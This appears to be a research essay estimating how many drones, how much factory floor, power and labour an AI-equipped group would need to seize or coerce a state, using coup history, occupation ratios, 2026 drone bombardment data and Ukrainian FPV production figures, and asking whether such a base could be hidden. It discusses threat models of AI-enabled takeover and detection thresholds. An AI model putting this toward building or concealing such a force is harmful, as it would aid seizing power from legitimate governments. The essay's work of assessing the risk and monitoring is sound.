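# How large a factory base an autonomous military force would need, and whether it could be hidden

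## The question and how the estimate is made

A coup d'état is the illegal seizure of a state by a small group, usually with the help of soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how advanced AI might change who can carry out a coup. Attempts were rare in mature democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that this is because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to stay loyal too.

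An autonomous force, meaning armed drones or robots that carry out missions without a human operator for each machine, has no soldiers who might refuse an order. But manufacturing it takes floor space, electricity, parts, workers, money and time, which together make up the force's footprint. Some researchers think a small group with advanced AI could build such a force before anyone understood what its factories were making. Sceptics think the factories would give the group away. Much of this disagreement is about physical quantities, which can be checked against figures from existing plants.

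### Two routes to a private army

The fullest version of the claim comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the strategic consequences of AI. In April 2025, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a danger he calls "self-built hard power", in which a private group creates its own armed force and overthrows the government with it. He knew of no private group that had ever developed a new technology and then used it to take over a country. But he thinks AI could make this possible, because within a couple of years a company could go from having no useful help with weapons design to having hundreds of millions of AI systems as good as human experts.

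Davidson's first route is secret. An AI company moves into robotics and opens a few factories that officially make industrial robots but actually make small military drones flown by AI systems. Robots do all the work, so no employees can notice the drones and report them. The resulting force takes symbolic targets, keeps hostile units from intervening and declares victory before anyone contests it, so it does not have to defeat the regular army. For this Davidson suggested "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", provided AI also helped the group build alliances and look stronger than it was. Whether 10,000 is enough depends on what the drones have to do once the government has fallen.

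Other numbers came up in the same conversation. Wiblin spoke of millions or tens of millions of drones. Davidson, discussing how a regime might hold on to power after a takeover, imagined a million drones following people around to make sure they did their work. In a scenario he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, thousands of small drones patrol a capital after the takeover. The range from 10,000 to 10 million machines spans a factor of a thousand, and a factory base that is easy to overlook at the low end may be enormous at the high end.

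In the second route, a company with the best AI spends years openly expanding into materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, and governments welcome the growth. Eventually it owns so much industry that it can switch production to weapons "within a few months", and Davidson thinks the threat of switching could be enough. Wiblin added that such a company would probably already be a military contractor, which would give it a legitimate reason to own the right machinery. Switching from legal production to arming the owner faster than others can react is known as breakout. In Forethought's scenario, the government triggers breakout by trying to break up a monopoly, and the chief executive responds by ordering his robots to build an army of tiny drones.

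Another variant falls between the two. In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a head of state who pushes through a military research project that includes a group of automated factories and quickly has them produce "nanobots or just amazing drones". He acknowledged that this relies on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent systems could do with relatively little physical infrastructure. An estimate based on existing plants can cover the drones but not the nanobots, because there are no nanobot factories to measure.

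Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a tiny group probably will not take over the United States, mainly because power is widely spread today and people can see the danger coming. But he was not confident enough to put the chance below 1 per cent.

### The reply that industry is slow and visible

Forethought accepts part of the sceptical case in its own report. It says that building a significant military force today is "inherently slow and visible", that it takes many people a long time, and that the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one. Wiblin asked Davidson whether the government would see this coming. Davidson answered that it might, if officials had good information throughout about what the company could do, but that nothing guarantees they would have it.

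On the Forethought account, AI mostly changes the need for people. If machines can do the designing and manufacturing, the project has no workforce to leak. This is a serious answer to one part of the objection, but the rest of the footprint remains. A robot that assembles drones takes up floor space, draws power, needs deliveries of motors, and has to be manufactured itself. Faster research doesn't remove these requirements either, because a design that takes a week instead of five years still has to go through a production line ten thousand times.

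Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that physical projects take longer than people expect, because factories take time to build, regulators take time to approve things, and machines that work as prototypes break down too often in service. He once visited a firm whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the firm was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Lee made this argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in a debate with Cotra about when AI systems could keep themselves running if every human died. That would be much harder than arming a conspiracy, but his reasons still apply in part.

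Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagrees. She thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and notes that firms already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Once production was doubling steadily, she would extrapolate from that trend. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth becomes predictable after it has started, but he questions when it will start and what repairs will cost.

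Lee's timescale affects Davidson's open route much more than the secret one. The open route needs the sort of industrial base Lee has in mind, with very large numbers of general-purpose robots, so a delay of 10 to 20 years would matter a great deal. The secret route needs 10,000 small drones, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer machines, and factories already make drones of that kind in quantity. The argument that production would grow too slowly is therefore weak against the secret route, and a sceptic has to argue instead that the preparations would be noticed.

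Whether a factory base could be hidden also depends on whether anyone is looking for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries agree to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using financial data and occasional physical inspections, as an early warning of automation. The proposal assumes that robot production leaves traces an outsider can follow, and implies that those traces are useful only once a monitoring system is in place.

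### From a force to a footprint

The estimate has four steps. The first is to specify the number and kind of machines in the force and the date by which they are needed. The number of machines has to come from the force's task, such as surrounding a few buildings for a day or policing a country for years, rather than from the factories.

Next comes division by the output of known plants. If a plant makes a known number of machines a year on a known area of assembly floor, the ratio gives its floor per unit of yearly output, in square metres. Call this ratio a, the number of machines wanted N, and the years of production T. The floor needed is then

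A = a × N ÷ T

and the same division, with machines per worker in place of machines per square metre, gives the workforce. The formula makes one trade-off plain. Floor multiplied by time is constant for a given force, so a group in a hurry needs a bigger plant and a group with a small plant needs longer, which gives others more time to find it. T covers production only. Finding a building, fitting it out and getting a new line to work all come before it, and for a complicated machine they can take longer than the production run.

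The third step converts the result into electricity, parts and money. The number of parts needed depends on how many machines are built and hardly at all on how long production takes. 10,000 quadcopters need 40,000 motors whether they are built in a month or over three years. Money is harder to estimate because published figures are usually prices, which may include profit, spares, training or a warhead, and wartime contracts can pay for new machinery as well as drones.

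The last step compares the footprint with detection thresholds, meaning the smallest footprint that a given observer has been shown to notice and identify. Satellites, customs officers and intelligence services each have their own threshold and detect different things, such as roofs and earthworks for satellites and shipments for customs officers. A force could fall below one observer's threshold and far above another's, which a comparison of total size alone would miss.

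All four steps use today's plants to judge a factory that a much more capable AI would run, so the result depends on how far today's figures would still apply. Better AI could cut the floor space, labour and waste needed per machine, but nobody has measured by how much. Existing plants at least give a starting point, and a reader who expects future factories to be ten times denser can divide the floor area by ten and see whether the conclusion changes.

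### Which output, and which area

The division is only as good as the two numbers that go into it, and both are easy to get wrong.

Output can mean capacity, planned output or actual output. Capacity is what a plant could make if it ran as designed, with enough parts, staff and orders. Planned output is what the owner or customer intends it to make in a given period. Actual output is what leaves the line in working order. The three differ because parts arrive late, money runs out, a new model interrupts production, or the plant runs one shift although its capacity figure assumes three. Reported figures can also be misleading, since a company that wants a contract has reason to quote capacity, and a government at war has reason to exaggerate its own production and sometimes its enemy's.

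Suppose a workshop with 3,000 square metres of assembly floor has the capacity to make 100,000 drones a year, is scheduled to make 60,000 and actually makes 30,000. Its floor area per drone of yearly output is 0.03 square metres by capacity, 0.05 by plan and 0.1 by actual output. The workshop is invented, but a spread this wide is not unusual. Dividing by capacity makes the factory look more than three times as productive as it is, and makes a secret force look correspondingly easier to build.

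Which figure to prefer depends on the question. For a plant that has to equip a force from nothing, actual output is the better guide, because a clandestine project would have its own supply problems. For breakout, capacity matters more, because the danger is that machinery now idle or making something else could be used to make weapons. If a source gives only one of the three figures, the other two are unknown, and it would be a mistake to fill them in without saying so.

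Area figures can be confused in a similar way. Assembly floor is the indoor space where people or robots put machines together and test them. Site land is everything inside the fence, which may include car parks, warehouses, dormitories, roads, a test field and ground held for later expansion. Companies tend to announce the larger figure. A 10-hectare site with a single one-hectare hall has 100,000 square metres of land and 10,000 of floor, so using the land figure would overstate the space each drone needs by a factor of ten. Using roof area can cause the opposite error, because a four-storey building has about four times as much floor as roof.

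The estimate uses floor area in the second step, because production depends on it, and visible area in the fourth, because satellite images show roofs and land. Neither area includes the plants that make motors, chips and battery cells. The estimate counts those components as parts, since almost every drone maker buys at least some of them.

### Electricity

Light assembly uses little power for its size. US commercial buildings had about 97 billion square feet of floor space in 2018 and used 6.8 quadrillion British thermal units of energy, about 60 per cent of it electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration's survey. That is roughly 130 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per square metre a year, averaged over offices, shops, warehouses, hospitals and other buildings. The survey excludes factories. A hall with soldering stations, test benches and compressors should use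 somewhat more than the average commercial building, and 200 kWh per square metre a year is a reasonable working figure, though it is a judgement and not a survey result. Plants that mould their own airframes or cure composite parts in ovens will use more, perhaps much more.

Making battery cells takes a great deal of energy, because the electrodes must be dried and the production rooms kept free of moisture. Simon Davidsson Kurland (2020), in *Energy use for GWh-scale lithium-ion battery production*, estimated that large plants use 50 to 65 kWh of electricity per kWh of cell capacity. Degen, Winter, Bendig and colleagues (2023), in *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion battery cells*, put the energy used in cell production lower, at about 20 to 38 kWh. The estimates probably differ because the studies cover different plants and include different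 parts of their energy use. The working figure here is 40 kWh per kWh, which lies between the two ranges, with 20 and 65 as the limits.

As an example, suppose a group builds Davidson's 10,000 drones in one year, in a workshop of 1,000 square metres, with a 0.2 kWh battery in each drone. The workshop and battery sizes are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic. At 200 kWh per square metre, the workshop uses 200,000 kWh. The batteries hold 2,000 kWh in total, and making their cells takes 40 kWh per kWh of capacity, or 80,000 kWh, with a range of 40,000 to 130,000. The total is 280,000 kWh, an average draw of about 32 kilowatts, or roughly the use of 26 American homes. If the group buys its cells, as most drone makers do, the cell factory uses the 80,000 kWh and the workshop's own use falls to that of 19 homes. Electricity use is therefore close to useless as a warning sign of a force this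 size. A force of 10 million of the same drones, built in one year at the same ratios, would need a thousand times as much, or 280 million kWh.

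## How many machines it would take to coerce a state

Davidson's 10,000 drones and the tens of millions that Wiblin mentioned would do different jobs. A group might only need to hold the centre of a capital for a few days while everyone else accepts the result. If people refuse to accept it, the group has to police them, perhaps for years. Or it could bombard the country until the government gave in, without trying to control the streets. Armies have tried all of this many times, and two wars in 2026 added a large record of drone bombardment.

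### Seizing a capital

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some succeed and others fail. He collected every known attempt between 1950 and 2000 and conducted hundreds of hours of interviews, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Seven of his eight case studies are from Ghana, and the other is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991.

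Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An officer who hears that a coup has begun does not know who is winning. He could be killed for backing the loser, so he tries to guess which side his colleagues will back, while they do the same. Plotters who seize the radio station and announce that the army is already with them can therefore make it true. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their decision. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, also reports Singh's finding that attempts are more likely to succeed when senior generals lead them, because generals have the connections to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded.

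Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 worked this way. Soldiers drove around the main army camp in Accra asking for support and at first got little. They shot dead an officer who argued with them. Several hours later word spread that Jerry Rawlings, who had led a successful coup in 1979, was behind the attempt, and the camp joined them. The elected government collapsed without a struggle.

Documented coups have used few troops, and troop numbers predict little about whether a coup succeeds. In 1966, by the usual account, about 600 soldiers came south from a garrison at Tamale and overthrew Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah. In February 1936, junior officers led more than 1,000 soldiers in occupying much of central Tokyo, but their coup collapsed within four days. The Turkish general staff counted 8,651 soldiers in the failed coup of July 2016. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern,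 but Capozza's mathematical model in *When Coups Win* gives a similar result. In the model, arms, command and closeness to the centre of power all help the plotters, but extra numbers do not.

Capozza also explains why the 50 per cent success rate is a poor guide to a newcomer's chances. Plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of execution, so the rate reflects their judgement of when to move. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups is widely used, also count only attempts by elites inside the state apparatus, which would exclude a company with a drone factory.

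Machines that belong to no army would change Singh's game. The 600 soldiers from Tamale had more influence than their firepower alone would have given them, because other officers could take their march as a sign of what the rest of the army might do. A swarm of drones from an unknown factory gives officers no such sign. If anything, it gives officers who might have fought each other a common enemy, so each officer's safest guess is that the others will resist.

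The restraint usual in coups might disappear too. Coups rarely kill many people, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* gives Singh's explanation that officers do not want to waste their soldiers' lives on a lost cause or fire on their own side. Defenders would not hesitate in the same way to shoot down drones. The attackers would not be losing soldiers, so they could keep fighting past the point where human plotters give up. Such a fight would be closer to an ordinary battle, where numbers matter.

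Some of the logic does carry over. If officers back whichever side they expect to win, a swarm that looks unbeatable could keep them in their barracks. A group's apparent strength can differ greatly from its actual strength. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters' support was disappearing, and the plotters lost their nerve. Davidson's condition that AI would help the group look stronger than it was therefore makes sense.

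But the government can use the same tactic. The Turkish rebels in 2016 occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone, and crowds then surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach concludes that neither side can now silence the other in a modern country. He also thinks Singh underrates loyalty. In Tokyo, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor personally ordered the army to suppress the revolt. After that, no one who mattered could support it. Elected governments in old democracies may command similar loyalty from their officers.

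These coups still allow a rough estimate. Suppose each soldier stands for one place that the plotters had to watch continuously, such as a door, a crossroads or a transmitter. If a small quadcopter flies for half an hour and then recharges for an hour and a half, watching one place takes four of them. The 600 soldiers in Accra then correspond to 2,400 drones, and the 8,651 in Turkey to about 35,000. Davidson's 10,000 is within that range. The calculation doesn't account for drones that the defenders shoot down, or for things a soldier can do that a quadcopter can't, like searching a building or guarding a prisoner. The range is reasonable for a force that has allies among the officers. The history of coups gives no number for a force without such allies, because no group has tried a coup without them.

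### Holding a population

After a successful coup, the new rulers inherit the army and police and may need few machines of their own. If soldiers and police refuse to serve them, machines have to do the policing, and the number needed depends on the country's population.

The usual starting point is *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), a short article by a RAND analyst. It draws on British experience in Malaya, where the authorities found that the number of guerrillas was a poor guide to how many troops they needed. Most of the force was protecting villages and controlling movement, and that work grows with the population. The article therefore compares operations by their force-to-population ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The table applies its ratios to a state of 5 million people and to the United States, which has about 340 million.

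| Case | Soldiers and police | Population | Per 1,000 | Same ratio, 5 million people | Same ratio, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | one per 450 people | – | 2.2 | 11,000 | 750,000 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 | 11,000 | 750,000 |
| Ordinary US policing, 1993 | – | – | 2.3 | 11,500 | 780,000 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 | 28,500 | 1.9 million |
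| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 | 33,000 | 2.2 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 | 100,000 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 | 100,000 | 6.8 million |

The low ratios come from places where most people accepted the authorities or where the force did not try to control the population. The UN mission in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and could not have coerced anyone. The Punjab figure is more relevant to a dictatorship. Indian forces there were accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still needed 115,000 people. Malaya's figure leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000. Including it would raise the ratio to about 58 per 1,000, although not all of its members were armed or active.

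The ratio of 20 per 1,000 later became a rule of thumb. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes it as the number Quinlivan thought success required, and recalls that his update before the 2003 invasion of Iraq called for 500,000 foreign troops. Quinlivan was more cautious in his 1995 article. He called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive", noted that not all of them ended in success, and treated a large force as necessary but not sufficient.

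Later researchers with more data have not found a threshold. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, studied 171 counterinsurgency campaigns for a 2011 article and found no good support for 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents as the point where a force starts to win. The Dupuy Institute compared the number of counterinsurgents with the number of insurgents instead. In 83 cases from after the Second World War, outcomes closely followed that ratio, and governments with more than ten to one nearly always won. If one person in a thousand took up arms in a country of 5 million, there would be 5,000 insurgents, and ten to one would mean 50,000 soldiers. If one in ten thousand did, 5,000 soldiers would be enough. The number of soldiers needed could therefore vary tenfold depending on how hated the new rulers are, which they can't know in advance.

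Replacing soldiers with machines would change some of this arithmetic, because soldiers need sleep and leave. If a soldier is on duty for 42 hours a week, guarding one place around the clock takes four soldiers, so 100,000 soldiers can cover 25,000 places. Covering the same places would take about 30,000 ground robots that could each work 20 hours a day, or 100,000 quadcopters that each fly for half an hour in every two hours. The number of machines needed therefore depends on their batteries, and the smallest and cheapest machines have the least advantage over soldiers.

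A foreign army also has to rotate its soldiers home, which machines don't need. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets only 12 months between deployments. At that rate, an occupation of 100,000 soldiers takes an army of about 300,000. Robots would need spares and repairs instead, and probably a smaller reserve.

Much of a soldier's work in these operations would stay the same. Someone would still have to learn who lives in a street, persuade people to talk, recognize who has a good reason to be out after curfew, and make arrests without starting a riot. The ratios also include clerks, mechanics and drivers, and a robot force would need something in their place. Cameras and AI analysis might let one machine watch many more people than a patrol can, but watching people doesn't by itself stop them, and no occupying force has tested how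 far this reduces the numbers. A cautious assumption is one machine for each soldier, which gives 100,000 machines for a state of 5 million and 6.8 million for the United States. If the machines last a year on average, the group would have to build that many again every year.

### Bombarding a state until it concedes

A group that cannot occupy a country might try to hurt it until the government gives in. *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape, is the best-known study of this idea and covers air campaigns through the twentieth century. Pape distinguished between punishment, which means making civilians suffer so that their government stops fighting, and denial, which means destroying the victim's ability to fight. He found that punishment rarely works, because people will bear heavy losses to keep their territory or independence. According to 19FortyFive, he concluded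 that air power almost always does more when it attacks armed forces than when it attacks civilians.

War on the Rocks notes that other scholars found his categories too mechanical. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critique named after the book, argues that denial is itself hard to achieve, especially for air power alone. That objection matters for a drone force, which would often act alone.

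Russia's campaign against Ukraine is the longest test so far of coercing a state with cheap drones. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and missiles in a single night, a record at the time, and set fire to the building of Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* described this as part of a punishment campaign. On 13–14 May 2026 Russia set a new record of 1,567 drones and 56 missiles in an attack that killed 24 people in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*.

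In November 2026 Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in night attacks, about 214 a night, and Ukraine stopped 5,284 of them, or 82 per cent. These figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a post on a blog that compiles daily reports. The post's totals need some caution, because it lists more missiles shot down (at least 194) than launched (at least 159). The share of drones stopped is close to that claimed by Ukraine's General Staff, which was 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November. Both counts depend on reports from Ukraine's defenders, and the General Staff's figures include decoys.

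Speed is making the drones harder to stop. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that in that last week Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the others, so a jet was about two and a half times as likely to get through. Jets made up 44 per cent of launches over the whole month and nearly 60 per cent in the last full week.

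Russian attacks killed or wounded more than 9,000 Ukrainian civilians in the first half of 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to UN monitors cited by the Atlantic Council. The attacks have brought Russia few political gains. In mid-November, after a week of US-mediated talks that made little progress, Russia stepped up its attacks on the power grid as winter set in. Ukraine had not accepted Russian terms, and since March it had been launching more long-range drones than Russia.

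CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* says Russia's bombardment is increasing pressure on Ukraine's president and his supporters to find a way out of the war, but it makes this point mainly about ballistic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 10.2 per cent of those in 2026, but often more than 85 per cent of Shahed-type drones. A group with drones but no ballistic missiles would have the weaker part of Russia's arsenal.

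Ukraine has used drones against Russia in the same way. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first eleven months of 2026, including 15,800 in November, according to a tally of its daily reports in Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Nobody outside the ministry can check these numbers. An analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) estimated as a rule of thumb that 10 per cent get through, which would mean about 1,760 drones reached their targets in November. If each carried 50 kilograms of explosive, they delivered about 88 tonnes that month, roughly three full loads for a single B-52 bomber. The drones are accurate enough to have set refineries alight, but they carry little explosive for a campaign meant to break a country's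 will.

Moscow has not conceded either, but Ukraine's drones seem to have achieved more against supply lines. According to the Atlantic Council, they have left the routes into occupied Crimea so exposed to attack that Russia is struggling to supply the peninsula, which has reported shortages of fuel and power. Pape would expect such attacks, a form of denial, to work better.

Iran's attacks on the Gulf states give a more mixed result. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at several Arab states as well as Israel. Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says* cites a newspaper count of 5,311 drones and 1,716 missiles by early June, although the figures for individual countries sum to about 300 less. *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the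 head of the Gulf Cooperation Council still put the total at more than 7,000 in November. Either Iran fired little after June or the figure was out of date.

Most of the drones came early. By 4 March the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 941 and intercepted 876, according to Andrew Mills's tally for Reuters. Kiprinform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks* (2026) gives 1,440 detected and 1,359 intercepted five days later, an interception rate of 94 per cent. The UAE intercepted only about 550 more in the three weeks after that count, based on the total of 1,914 that TRT World reported at the end of March. Janes gives a similar total of 1,977 drones engaged by 31 March.

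Attacks on the Gulf caused damage despite a 94 per cent interception rate. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counted 172 attacks on oil plants, airports and other non-military infrastructure by 30 July, and more than 70 per cent of them caused damage. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, counts attacks rather than individual drones, and a single drone that gets through is enough to start a fire. Its count also includes missiles, so the effect of the drones alone is unclear.

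The Gulf states responded differently. The UAE restored flights and trade with Iran after a ceasefire in April but kept its ties with the United States and Israel. ACLED recorded no further attacks on Emirati infrastructure between a US–Iranian memorandum in June and the end of July. Kuwait and Bahrain stayed hostile and attacked Iran themselves in early July. Saudi Arabia struck militias inside Iraq later that month over drone attacks on its oil facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran-Backed Iraqi Militias Targeted Six Regional Countries with Drones* (2026). Bombardment may therefore have helped bring about a friendlier policy from one rich state with a lot of trade to lose, but it did not change who governed any of the four.

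A private group would want the government to hand over power, a much larger demand than restored flights and the sort that people resist hardest. It would also be in a weaker position than Russia or Iran, because its factories would probably be inside the country it was attacking, where the army could drive to them. The group would need to have most of its drones in stock before the first launch, or to win very quickly. A strike on the armed forces would suit it better than a long campaign against cities, and small drones launched covertly close to airfields have already destroyed aircraft on the ground.

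No campaign has shown how many drones it takes to make a government surrender power. In November, Russia was launching long-range drones at a rate of about 77,000 a year, and Ukraine was still fighting. That figure is best treated as a minimum for a determined country of Ukraine's size. A smaller country might give way sooner, but the Gulf cases are too few and too different to show how much sooner.

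### Three force sizes

| Aim | Number of machines | Where the number comes from | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a capital for a few days | 10,000 small drones (range 2,400 to 35,000) | Coups by 600 to 8,651 soldiers, at four drones per soldier; Davidson's own guess is 10,000 | Low. The soldiers' numbers are fairly good, but those coups depended on other officers joining in, and no one has tried one with machines |
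| Hold a population | 100,000 machines for 5 million people; 6.8 million for the United States | 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 people, with one machine for each | Moderate for the rough size if most soldiers and police refuse to serve. Low for the exact figure: the Punjab ratio would cut it by about 70 per cent, and nobody knows how many soldiers a machine replaces |
| Bombard a state until it gives up power | More than 77,000 long-range strike drones a year | Russia's launches against Ukraine in November 2026, multiplied by 12 | Fairly high that this rate did not force Ukraine to concede by late 2026. Very low on what would, since the number has no known upper limit |

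## Small attack drones: Ukraine's assembly lines

The smallest of the three forces is 10,000 small drones to hold the centre of a capital. It is the easiest to compare with real production, because Ukraine makes millions of small attack drones a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers through the onboard camera and that usually explode at the end of their only flight.

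### How many Ukraine makes

Ukraine produced 800,000 drones of all types in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. A deputy defence minister, Serhiy Boev, gave the 2026 target of 7 million. FPV drones make up most of the total. The then defence minister said the army would have 3 million of them by the end of 2025, according to Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025).

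Ukraine has probably passed the 7 million, although the evidence is statements by people with reason to sound optimistic. In July 2026 President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). In August the head of an arms makers' association said that by April firms had delivered more than 92 per cent of the previous year's volume (RBC-Ukraine, *Як FPV-дрони створили в Україні нову оборонну галузь*, 2026). That would be about 2.8 million FPVs in at most four months, or more than 8 million a year at that pace. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the figure for 2026 at 8 to 9 million FPVs. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) presents this as a plan, while Glavcom's *Військовий ЗСУ розкрив, скільки FPV-дронів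 вироблено в Україні у 2026 році* (2026) presents it as drones already made.

The defence ministry's statement in October that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times is harder to use. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported it under an incorrect headline. The ministry was counting deliveries, not production, and growth to almost 3.7 times the earlier number is a rise of almost 270 per cent. A UK government figure suggests lower production. In an announcement recent enough to mention the war in Iran, the government says Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, which is only 2.4 million a year. Either that figure is out of date, or many drones sit in stock or break before anyone flies them, or some of the production claims are too high.

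In January 2026 more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPVs a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The army had received 3 million in the previous year, so the industry seems to have delivered less than 40 per cent of what it could make. Several companies say they would make more if they had more orders, which suggests that a lack of money limited output more than a lack of floor space or workers did.

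### From one bench to a line of nine

Vyrii Industries, one of Ukraine's most successful FPV makers, explained its assembly method at a conference in May 2026. One person used to assemble four to six drones a day. Now nine people work in a line, where the first puts the frame together, the second mounts the motors, the third does the wiring, and so on. The line finishes a drone every three minutes (Volynskyi, *A drone made every three minutes*, 2026).

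The line finishes a drone every three minutes. Nine people each spend three minutes on a drone, so each one takes 27 minutes of work, compared with 80 to 120 minutes under the old method if the working day was eight hours. The line makes 160 drones in an eight-hour shift, or about 18 per worker. With one shift a day and 250 working days a year, it would make 40,000 drones a year.

The gain came from organisation rather than from robots. 24 Kanal's *Больше дронов за те же деньги* (2026) gives the company's explanation that new workers reach full speed sooner because each learns one small step instead of how to build a whole drone. Under the old system a drone might get two minutes of work and then wait two hours for the next step. On the line, drones don't pile up between steps, so the company has less money tied up in unfinished stock.

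These are the company's own figures, from an event where it was also recruiting. Three minutes is presumably the speed when nothing goes wrong, and the nine workers don't include the inspector who checks each finished drone. But the figure is believable. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that Neros, an American FPV maker, needed less than an hour of human labour per drone in March 2025, while still assembling by hand with good tools. At that rate, one worker makes at least eight drones in an eight-hour day.

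Ukrainian Armored Vehicles, an established defence contractor, makes 20,000 FPVs a month and sells them with the warhead attached. They cost roughly $500 each, according to Espreso's *Ukraine's UB60D combat drone output reaches 20,000 per month* (2026). Combat trials were in January 2024, but series production started only in August 2025, a month after the drone received its military certificate. The company reached 20,000 a month within about five months of starting series production. Its chief executive said it could make two or three times as many with enough orders. At Vyrii's current speed, making 20,000 drones a month would take about 54 assemblers, compared with about 190 under Vyrii's old method.

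TAF Drones, another large producer, grew more slowly, from 6,000 to 40,000 drones a month over a year, according to its founder in dev.ua's *“40,000 per month.” How Ukrainian TAF Drones reached mass production of drones* (2024). In the first half of 2024, its revenue from importing parts was about three times its revenue from drones. Because of Russian attacks, TAF makes its batteries and drones in different places, which the founder said makes quality control difficult.

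*Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025), an NPR report, describes a much smaller operation in a basement flat in Kyiv, where a former barista manages a few volunteers who solder and assemble about 100 attack drones a month. One volunteer was soldering motors within a couple of weeks of starting. If three people work there full time, each finishes one or two drones a day, a tenth of the rate on Vyrii's line. The manager knew of at least 15 similar workshops in the city. Fifteen workshops of that size would make 18,000 drones a year, more than Davidson's whole force. These workshops are hiding from Russia, but their own government wants their drones. Nobody has tried to hide workshops on that scale from a hostile police force.

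### Plants with a published floor area

Vyrii keeps its factory's location secret because Russia attacks drone plants, and Ukrainian companies generally have little reason to publish details of their buildings. The best figures for factory floor area come from abroad.

Neros moved from a garage into a 15,000-square-foot (about 1,400-square-metre) building in Los Angeles in March 2024. Sixteen months later, in July 2025, it was making about 1,500 drones a month there, according to C4ISRNET (2025). That is 18,000 a year, or 0.08 square metres of floor per drone of yearly output. An interviewer on StationLM estimated the building's maximum output at 10,000 to 30,000 drones a year, so it was already using a fair share of its capacity.

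Neros's new building in Torrance has 23,226 square metres, and by August 2026 the company was making about 1,200 drones a week, or 62,000 a year, according to DroneXL (2026). That is 0.37 square metres per drone, nearly five times as much as in the old building. The same interviewer gave the new building's capacity as a million drones a year, which would require only 0.023 square metres per drone, a sixteenth of the figure based on actual output. Neros now aims to make 10,000 drones a month by the end of 2026. It had earlier planned to reach that rate by the end of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *FPV Drone Manufacturer Plans to Deliver 1 Million Drones a Year*.

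PDW, another American maker, opened a plant of 90,000 square feet (8,361 square metres) in Alabama in 2025. Its stated capacity is 5,000 FPVs and 350 larger drones a month, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2025). That works out to 0.13 square metres per drone of annual capacity. PDW also designs and test-flies its drones there.

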